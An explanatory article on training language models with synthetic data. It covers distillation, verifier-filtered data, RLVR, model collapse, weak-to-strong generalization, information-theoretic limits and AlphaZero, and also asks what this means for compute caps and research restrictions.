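# Synthetic training data checked by a verifier, and whether a model trained on it can surpass its teacher

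## Teachers, students and verifiers

Synthetic data is AI training material produced by an automated procedure, usually another model, rather than written by people for the purpose. Suppose a language model writes solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, and 600 of them end in the right answer. A developer can train a second model on all 1,000, in which case it learns from the 400 wrong solutions just as it does from the right ones. Or the developer can compare each final answer with an answer key and train only on the 600 that match. The first model wrote all the solutions in both training sets, but the smaller set was selected using information from outside that model. Researchers disagree about whether such selection only cleans the data or can make the second model better than the first.

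The model that writes the solutions is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the weights to make the desired text more probable. Developers first pre-train a model on an immense body of internet text, then refine it for particular uses in post-training. Post-training used to need much human labour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes a shift towards synthetic data that is reducing that labour.

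Definitions of "synthetic" data differ. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from a course on post-training, includes any training data generated at least partly by another AI model. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) defines training material as synthetic if an automated pipeline produced it. This definition includes automatic rewards and machine-written attempts even when people wrote the original problems, and it does not use "synthetic" to mean "fake".

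The wider definition has the advantage of covering pipelines with no teacher model. A short script can pick the number 7, multiply it by 3, add 5, and print the exercise "3x + 5 = 26" with its answer. A physics simulator can record what happens when a robot arm drops a cup. Such data may be very useful, but a student trained on it has no teacher to surpass.

### Copying and checking

Distillation means training a student to reproduce what a teacher produces, and Lambert separates two uses of the word. In the older, technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 8. An ordinary training text contains only the word "Canberra", while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer. Training reduces −Σ q<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>,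 where q<sub>k</sub> is the teacher's probability for the k-th possible token and p<sub>k</sub> is the student's. This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The idea of fitting a small model to the predictions of a larger system goes back to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its classic form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they called the teacher's probabilities "soft targets".

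In everyday use, distillation now means training a weaker model on text written by a stronger one. If the developer doesn't independently check that text for correctness, it is imitation data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had its large model R1 write out worked reasoning and then trained smaller students on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already exists, though it can spread advanced capabilities quickly and cheaply.

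A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate output. The answer key in the opening example is a verifier. For a computer program, the verifier may be a suite of tests that runs the code and compares its output with the expected output. For a formal mathematical proof, it may be a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds database look-ups for factual questions and, for games, the record of who won.

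In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also use "verifier" for language models that judge another model's answer. They warn that no verifier is always right. For example, a program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". The opening contrast depends on whether the verdict is independent of the teacher. Synthetic data is verifier-grounded when someone keeps, ranks or rewards it according to a verdict that does not depend on the teacher's own judgment. Data does not meet that condition if the teacher selects it by keeping the solutions it already judged correct.

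A developer can use the verifier's verdicts in more than one way. The opening example used rejection sampling, which usually involves many attempts at each problem. The teacher writes solutions, the verifier discards those that fail, and the student trains on the rest as if they were ordinary text. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a model according to a score for its own outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the score comes from the verifier, and there is no fixed set of training texts. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes several candidate solutions to each question, the verifier gives each solution a 1 or a 0, and an update to the weights makes the successful solutions more likely and the failures less likely.

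If the model makes four attempts at a problem and gets one right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. In the version that DeepSeek-R1 popularised, the training program subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for the right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one, and then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. A positive result raises the probability of that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Wrong attempts therefore also affect training, whereas rejection sampling would discard them. But if all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so every result is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Gupta and Joshi trace the term RLVR to Tülu 3, a published post-training recipe, and note that the approach now underlies most open reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before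 they answer.

### Who the teacher can be

In RLVR, a model trains on its own attempts, so the metaphor of teacher and student fits less well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers self-distillation and self-improvement under "teacher identity". Which model counts as the teacher affects what it would mean to surpass it.

In the familiar case, the teacher is stronger than the student, as with R1 and its small students. A student that surpassed such a teacher would have gained something it could not get from the teacher alone. A student may also have several teachers. Lambert describes developers who train separate specialists, for example in mathematics and programming, and then distil them into a single student. That student could be the best model of the group overall and still perform worse than each specialist in that specialist's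 field.

The teacher and student can also share the same architecture (the layout of layers and connections), which researchers call the born-again setting. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that the student can outperform the teacher in this setting, so even plain copying does not strictly limit a student to its teacher's level. Lambert reports a variant in which one model plays both parts. The teacher is the model with a hint added to its input, such as a note that its code contains a certain bug. The student is the same model, with the same weights but no hint, and it trains towards the answers it would have given with the hint.

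The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. This happens in RLVR from one update to the next, and in expert iteration, where a system repeatedly searches for good outputs, trains on them, and searches again with the improved model. Surpassing the teacher is then a low bar, since any training that helps at all will do it. The harder test is whether many rounds take the model well past where it started, or past every other model that could have been its teacher. The claim that checked data produces students better than their teachers could refer to any of these cases, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

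### Why a limit on computing power would leak

The distinction between copied and checked data has recently become a political matter. Some researchers want governments to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Their proposals tend to start with computing power, which is comparatively easy to police because the largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The usual measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has such a limit as its main provision. Later drafts cover more than computing power. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would also restrict certain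 AI research.

Their reason is that computation is only one of the things that make a model capable. Better training methods and better data yield more from the same number of operations, so capability could keep rising under a cap on computation alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that, historically, developers have needed about a third as many operations each year to reach a given level of capability. The estimate rests on a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the study's result as a halving of the requirement every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. If the yearly rate held, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 333 next year and about four in five years' time. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and, eventually, for ordinary consumer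 computers. The requirement can also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold by itself, which equals about two years of progress.

A strict enough ceiling on computation might also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need computers to find them. Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the proposal by Scher and colleagues, tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation the original experiments had used. Either a ceiling at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, or a limit of eight high-end chips per developer would still have allowed about half of the innovations. The estimates leave out failed experiments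 and later trials at larger scale, so the true requirements may have been higher. However, researchers under a ceiling would presumably have used computation more sparingly.

A more serious doubt concerns where the measured gains came from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence, much of it extrapolated from small experiments, that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the move to the transformer and a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help most in large training runs. If that is right, a limit on computation would slow much of the progress in methods as well as the growth in scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, accept that many of the biggest advances depend on scale, but they also identify improvements that help small models just as much, and they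 conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping all of it. Methods therefore seem able to improve even when computation is limited, but how fast is very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay published by Epoch AI that gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's, puts the yearly gain at around tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

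Better data may account for a large share of that gain, though the size of the share is uncertain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data has contributed far more than most improvements in algorithms. He makes an exception for RLVR but adds that it depends vitally on its datasets. The Epoch AI essay calls the general view plausible, partly because models had kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. Barnett's catalogue cannot settle the matter because it covers only pre-training, and RLVR is part of post-training. The estimates are weakest for post-training, which includes the methods that combine a teacher with a verifier.

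Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" before they recommend it, and Barnett grants that it would delay the benefits of AI together with the risks. Anyone who accepts those costs still has to define restricted research, the work an agreement or law would prohibit or supervise because it advances AI capabilities. Synthetic data makes the line hard to draw. A company that trains a small model on a large model's answers and a company that trains a model on its own machine-checked proofs are both producing synthetic data, but the first may only be spreading an existing ability while the second may be creating a new one. Whether they differ in this way depends on the empirical question of whether training on checked data lets a student surpass its teacher, and if so, which kind of teacher and by how much. Even if it does, whether the legal definition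 of restricted research should depend on a verifier having checked the teacher's output before the student trains on it is a separate question.

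## Training on a teacher's output without a check

In the simplest kind of imitation, a developer sends questions to a teacher, collects the answers, and trains the student to make those answers more probable. If the teacher answers a question s with the tokens u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>J</sub>, training reduces the loss

−Σ<sub>j</sub> log p(u<sub>j</sub> | s, u<sub>1</sub> … u<sub>j−1</sub>),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after the question and the tokens before it. A developer who can also see the teacher's probabilities can have the student match them at every position. The loss is then the sum −Σ q<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub> from the previous section, added up over every position in the answer. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text, so outsiders who copy it mostly have to train on sampled answers.

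Neither loss depends on whether an answer is right. Lambert shows that the average loss is the entropy of the teacher's answers plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. The entropy measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and training the student cannot change it. The divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it falls to zero only when the two are equal, which gives the student the teacher's error rate. For example, a teacher might answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise give the same wrong answer. A student that does exactly the same has an average loss of 0.50 (with natural logarithms). A student that gets the question right 99 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.93, so training would push it back towards the teacher's mistake.

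A student that copies its teacher imperfectly can do worse than the teacher. During training it continues text that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own. Once it writes a token that the teacher would not have written, it has to continue a kind of text it never saw in training, which makes another error more likely. Lambert borrows an older analysis of imitation learning in which the total loss can grow with the square of the answer's length, so an answer twice as long could accumulate four times the loss. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. In the same analysis, this makes the loss grow only in proportion to length, though Lambert cautions that for language models the analysis is more of an analogy. On-policy distillation still trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so it makes the copy more faithful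 but doesn't give the student a better model to copy.

### Style and competence

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, largely from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitating models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote each one, and rated around 70 per cent of those models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

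Tests with known answers gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. Training on the broad collection of conversations lowered the score of a 7-billion-weight model from 17 to 10 per cent, and that of a 13-billion-weight model from 20 to 15. The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13 per cent of the time. The most heavily trained student did so 81 per cent of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent.

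Imitation worked better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the two models' scores to 22 and 27 per cent. They thought this was because models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, and the broad collection, perhaps a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, was far too small to convey everything ChatGPT could do. They expected better base models to help more than further imitation, and thought the target model's capabilities roughly limited what its imitators could do.

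The conditions behind this finding have changed since 2023. Lambert says that models of ChatGPT's generation were not reliable enough to write training data, and that synthetic data in post-training only began to work with GPT-4-class models. Datasets have also grown. OpenThoughts 3, an open set of reasoning data from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens, roughly 67 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Lambert thinks distillation now beats most human writers at scale for teaching models to follow instructions.

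*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examines whether students trained on a teacher's reasoning merely mimic it or master reasoning. The distilled students averaged 90 per cent accuracy over six reasoning tasks, with 67 per cent on the hardest. The paper separately measures effort, by whether a model writes more reasoning on problems that take people longer. A student could be accurate without distributing effort as its teacher does. The accuracy scores are also weak evidence about unchecked copying, because developers often filter such reasoning for right answers before training a student on it.

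*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a way to identify what a student learned from its teacher. For each sentence the distilled student writes on a new question, the method compares the probabilities assigned by the teacher and by the student before distillation. It attributes the sentence to whichever model gives it a much higher probability. Some sentences are probable under both models, and distillation may have made them more so. Even a sentence attributed to the teacher may be one the student would occasionally have written before distillation. Imitation can therefore make a rare skill dependable, which the contrast between style and competence does not quite capture.

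### Model collapse

If each student becomes the next teacher, each model's errors carry over to the one trained on its output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the models' outputs become less varied along such a chain, and that rare kinds of output disappear first.

For example, suppose a model trains on 1,000 sentences written by people, one of which mentions an ocelot. The model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new sentences to train its successor. The probability that none of them mentions an ocelot is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain has data about ocelots. A subject with 100 mentions might drift to 90 or 110, but it is very unlikely to disappear in one round. Over many rounds, rare subjects disappear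 and the text becomes more uniform, even though every model learns its data perfectly. Real models also make mistakes, and one model's false statements become training data for the next.

Li and colleagues saw a similar drift in a model that judged whether answers followed instructions. The judge had to infer the criteria, and each new version trained on the previous version's verdicts. The judge accepted fewer of the same answers each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each critique looked reasonable by itself, so someone inside the process could easily have missed the decline. Li and colleagues explain the decline with an argument from information theory, which the next section sets out.

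The main reply to the worry about collapse is that developers have no reason to discard the human data. If the original 1,000 sentences stay in the training set, the ocelot appears in every round, however much machine-written text is added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this case in 2024. Li and colleagues cite their work as finding that collapse is worst when synthetic data progressively replaces real data, and that mixing in real data at each round can mitigate it. Lambert goes further and calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He attributes it mostly to single models training on their own unfiltered output, and he recommends using diverse teachers, removing duplicates and applying strong quality filters, as well as including human data.

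Lambert is probably right about current practice, since few developers would train a model in the way that produces the worst collapse. But the remedies add something from outside the loop, such as human text, another model or a filter. They show that synthetic data need not ruin a model, but not that a model can improve by copying itself.

### Many teachers with different mistakes

The claim that a copy cannot beat its source has a proof, and the proof has conditions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a student that learns from the pooled answers of k experts, all equally likely to answer any given question. If the student fits the data perfectly, its probability for each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score R is then the average of their scores:

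R(student) = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> R(expert<sub>i</sub>) ≤ the best expert's R.

This holds if the student samples answers in proportion to its probabilities, which means a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable answers, and near zero the student nearly always gives its top choice. For example, if four out of ten chess players find the good move in a position and the other six split evenly between three blunders, a student trained on their moves plays the good move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature zero it plays the good move almost every time, because that move is more common than any single blunder.

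Zhang and colleagues tested this with small transformers that learned chess from the written moves of human games on the website Lichess. The models were not given the board or the rules. Each trained only on games between players rated up to a certain limit, and the researchers measured its strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, and the model trained on players up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them.

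The gain came from avoiding occasional blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The moves in the 1500 data were less varied than those in the 1000 data, at least in positions common enough to compare. The researchers say their result is not evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions beyond a human expert.

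The teachers here were people, who have no temperature setting to lower. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a student can beat a single expert who plays perfectly except for random errors. But if that expert were a language model, its developer could lower its temperature too, and a student that copied it perfectly would then have no advantage. A fair test of whether a student surpasses a model therefore has to run both at their best settings.

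Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, produced a larger gain under artificial conditions. They invented facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, trained on the writings of 100 such experts, answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero and close to 20 per cent at temperature 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the true answer and the other 80 gave many different false ones, so the true answer was the most common. Real people often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer is false.

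A student trained on the pooled writing of several experts can also beat each of them without a vote, if the experts mostly write about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, so each averages 60 per cent over both fields. If neither ever writes about the other's subject, a student that imitates their combined writing perfectly averages 90 per cent, even at temperature 1. It beats both experts overall but only matches each of them in their own field. This does not contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

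Abreu and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the student combines facts from different experts. One expert might know who composed a song, and another might know where that composer was born. Only the student could then use what both wrote to say where the song's composer was born.

### Strong students of weak teachers

A student may also have useful knowledge before it meets the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, trained small models on correct labels for a task and had them label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels and treated its score as the ceiling. The result of interest is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

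(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 70, it has recovered half the gap.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing, but how much they gained depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers but over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, they recovered only about 10 per cent.

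Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to the student's pre-training. A large model has already learned much about sentiment from ordinary text, and the teacher's labels mainly indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. Because the student doesn't copy the teacher fully, it gets some questions right that the teacher got wrong. The researchers expect that a student with unlimited labels would imitate the teacher perfectly and show no gain. They saw signs of this on the preference task, where students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the labels. The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the widest gap in size between teacher and student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks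 from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

The effect of a wider gap between student and teacher is less clear. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the recovered share fell steadily as the teacher lagged further behind. Burns and colleagues found the same on chess puzzles, where it helped to use a chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for a somewhat larger one. On the language tasks, however, larger students recovered more. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may overstate how well the method works, because the students' pre-training text already contained human-level work on similar tasks.

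In these experiments the teacher may do more than bring out what the student has already learned. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with open models, using 12 pairs of teacher and student on 15 tasks. The students began with an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent. Their teachers, smaller models trained for the task, averaged 4.1 points higher. After learning from the teachers' labels, the students gained 7.4 points and finished 3.3 points above their teachers.

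To separate the sources of the gain, Goel and colleagues compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels. Where the copy was right and the teacher wrong, the student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, which the teacher's knowledge cannot explain. Where the teacher was right and the copy wrong, the student was right 42.2 per cent of the time, which the researchers credit to knowledge the teacher passed on. Chance may account for some of this, since Burns and colleagues had turned these tasks into two-way choices, where a guess is right half the time. But students also gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own, and a weaker form of this pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. If the researchers' explanation is right, this source of gain may be shrinking, because Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 language models,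 the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

The born-again students from the previous section, which can outperform a teacher with the same architecture, are a less certain exception. Burns and colleagues note that the students in the original experiments (Furlanello and colleagues, 2018) also had access to the correct labels, so they were not learning from the teacher alone.

### Where the ceiling lies

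A student that copies one teacher perfectly and samples its answers in the same way has a strict ceiling, because its expected score equals the teacher's on the kinds of question in the training data. If the student instead gives its most probable answer, scattered errors disappear, and the limit becomes the accuracy of the teachers' most common answer. With several specialist teachers, the limit in each field is the best specialist's level, provided that specialists supply most of the data in their own fields.

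A student with knowledge of its own has a higher limit. Goel and colleagues estimate it by counting every question that the teacher, or the student when trained on correct labels, could answer. That limit was 14.1 points above the students' starting accuracy, and they gained about half of those points. These figures come from short classification tasks and may not carry over to long written reasoning. In each of these experiments, the teachers' output or the student's earlier training already contained the right answers or the facts needed to work them out.

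## What a check adds

The student has its earlier training and the teacher's answers. A verifier adds a verdict on each answer. Real verifiers make mistakes, but the effect is easiest to work out for a verifier that never does.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the teacher answers question x with y, and let a(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts that answer and 0 if it rejects it. The teacher's success rate on the question, p, is the total probability of the acceptable answers:

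p = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y|x) a(x, y).

When the developer throws out the rejected answers, the probability of each answer among those that remain is

π<sub>kept</sub>(y|x) = π(y|x) a(x, y) / p.

For example, a teacher might solve a problem correctly by algebra 15 per cent of the time, solve it correctly with a diagram 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise get it wrong, so that p = 0.2. After filtering, 75 per cent of the solutions use algebra and 25 per cent use a diagram. Each correct method is now five times as common as before. But algebra is still three times as common as the diagram, and any method the teacher never uses is still missing.

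If a teacher solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, a plain copy of it would do the same, while a student that perfectly learned the distribution of solutions that pass the verifier would solve it every time. But the developer can only filter solutions that the teacher has written. If the teacher makes 16 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or about 3 per cent, so about 97 per cent of problems like this one would have a correct solution in the training set. A student that learns those solutions can approach 97 per cent on these problems with one attempt at each, whereas the teacher would need 16 attempts and a verifier to pick out a correct one.

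If p is only 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting a correct solution in 16 attempts falls to 1.6 per cent, and the developer would need about 3,570 attempts per problem to get back to 97 per cent. If p is zero, the filter yields nothing, however many attempts the teacher makes. A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, so p is rarely exactly zero, but a p of one in a trillion is no better in practice.

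The teacher also has to have a 20 per cent success rate on each problem, not only on average. Suppose it always solves 200 of the 1,000 problems and never solves the other 800. Its average is still 20 per cent, but the filter keeps only solutions to the 200 problems it already solves every time, so the student gains nothing on them.

Lowering the temperature can bring a similar improvement without a verifier, as it did for the chess models trained on weak players, but not when the teacher's most common answer is wrong. A teacher might give the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent. Near temperature zero it would nearly always give that wrong answer, and a majority vote over many attempts would choose it too, but the verifier would still keep only the right answer.

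These calculations cover only problems that the teacher attempted and the verifier checked. For those problems, the developer could store the accepted answers in a table instead of training a student. Training is worthwhile if the student also gets better at new problems, but the formula cannot predict whether it will.

### Information from outside the loop

Li and colleagues use information theory to explain why a model that trains on its own output needs a signal from elsewhere. Their basic quantity is mutual information, written I(X;Z), which is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be whatever makes answers right in some task, D the training data and Z the trained model. If training uses only D and random numbers, then

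I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

By the data processing inequality, no processing of the data can add information about X that the data lacked. When each model trains only on the output of the one before, the earlier model takes the place of the data, so I(X;Z<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(X;Z<sub>t</sub>). At best the information stays constant from one model to the next, but in practice some of it is lost. Li and colleagues attribute model collapse to this loss.

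If training also uses an external signal S, such as a verifier's verdicts, the limit becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D).

The last term is the amount that S reveals about X to someone who already has D. Suppose a question has four possible answers that are equally likely given D, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The teacher can't reduce it by writing more about the four options. But if the teacher picks option B and a verifier rejects it, three options remain and the uncertainty falls to 1.58 bits. If the verifier accepts B, the uncertainty falls to zero. The probability of acceptance is one in four, so the verdict reduces the uncertainty by 0.81 bits on average.

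Random sampling alone adds no information about X. As Li and colleagues describe it, sampling supplies varied candidates and the signal selects among them, so a loop needs both. The signal must also stay independent of the model. A judge that changes along with the student gradually stops being external, and the loop is then back to receiving no information from outside.

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when acceptance and rejection are equally likely. If the probability of acceptance, p, is 0.2, a verdict carries about 0.72 bits on average. At p = 0.001 it carries only about 0.01 bits, because the verifier rejects almost everything and the developer learns very little from another rejection. A solution written by a person carries far more information, but Li and colleagues argue that much of it is irrelevant. If a theorem has 1,024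 equally good proofs, a student that has to reproduce a particular one must learn 10 bits just to identify it. They think this is why training on verdicts usually generalises better than training on reference solutions. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the inequality, and they call their framework primarily qualitative.

Their account does not separate imitation data from verifier-grounded data. They count a fixed teacher model as an external signal, since its answers can inform a student that knows less. But a teacher's unchecked answers contain no information about the task that the teacher doesn't already have. For the student to know more than its teacher, the extra information has to come from the student's own earlier training or from a signal that would also have been new to the teacher.

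### Computation as the source of the gain

Proof checkers are among the most reliable verifiers, yet they fit this account badly. The axioms and the rules of logic already determine whether a proof is valid. If the data include them, someone with unlimited computing power could work out every verdict without the checker, so the term I(X;S|D) is zero and the loop counts as closed. The model's weights may not contain the rules even if the data do, but the checker can still add only a little information. The rules fit into a fairly short program, and over the whole of training the checker cannot add more bits than that program contains, however many proofs it checks.

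Mutual information, however, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer has no uncertainty about the prime factors of 8,633, because the number determines them. Someone with a pencil has to try 24 primes in turn before finding that 8,633 = 89 × 97, but can confirm those factors with a single multiplication once somebody proposes them. Although the search produces no information in Shannon's sense, the person with the pencil now knows the factors.

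Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put this idea into a definition. They restrict the observer to a set V of prediction methods that it can actually carry out. H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome) that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

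I<sub>V</sub>(X→Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information in Shannon's sense about the sender's plans as the plain text, since one determines the other. But a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information.

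Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to synthetic data in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They point out that a language model's random sampling runs on a pseudorandom number generator, so the whole process is deterministic, and by the classical theorems its output can add no information to the model and data that went into it. They propose to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They separate structure, which the observer can absorb and perhaps reuse, from apparent randomness, which it cannot predict, and call the amount of structure "epiplexity".

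An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that computation does not always produce anything worth learning. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and the models learned it quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Rule 30 produced results that looked random, and the models made no progress. With rule 54, the models kept improving. The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced much structure that the models could learn.

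The experiment had no verifier, and Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a model can learn something new to it from material generated by a fixed procedure, even though the procedure adds no information in the classical sense. This answers the objection that checked proofs cannot teach a model anything because the axioms already imply them.

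The source of the improvement therefore depends on the verifier. An answer key written by people supplies facts, and so does a laboratory experiment. A proof checker mostly lets the developer turn computation into knowledge, because the teacher can make thousands of attempts and the checker can identify a successful one with little computation. In the example with p = 0.2, the student does in one attempt what took the teacher 16 attempts and 16 checks. A model can also learn to do in one attempt what previously took it many without a verifier, for instance by training on the majority vote over its own answers. But then it can only learn to give more quickly the answer it already gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, more computation makes the mistake more consistent.

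### AlphaZero

Board games are the purest example of learning from computation, because everything about a game follows from its rules. In 2017 DeepMind built two programs, AlphaGo Zero and then AlphaZero, that started with random moves and learned by playing against themselves, without any human games.

Each program uses a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number v that estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs simulations of possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has not yet tried much. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The more simulations explore a move, the higher the probability the search gives it. For example, the network might give move A 60 per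 cent and move B 30 per cent, but the search might then find that A loses a group of stones a few moves later. If 1,360 of the 1,600 simulations explore B, the search gives B 85 per cent.

When the game ends, the program applies the rules to find the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss (AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw). Training then reduces

(z − v)² − Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> log m<sub>k</sub>,

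where π<sub>k</sub> is the search's probability for move k and m<sub>k</sub> is the network's, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part makes the network better at predicting who will win. The sum is the same loss as in distillation. The student is the network by itself, and the teacher is the same network with a search to help it. The student learns to choose B immediately, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. DeepMind (2017) describes the gain from each round as small, but the rounds add up.

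Nobody checks whether B was the best move. The search relies partly on the network's own estimates of who is winning, and the only independent check is the final result of the game. But those results keep correcting the estimates, which stops them from drifting away from what actually wins games.

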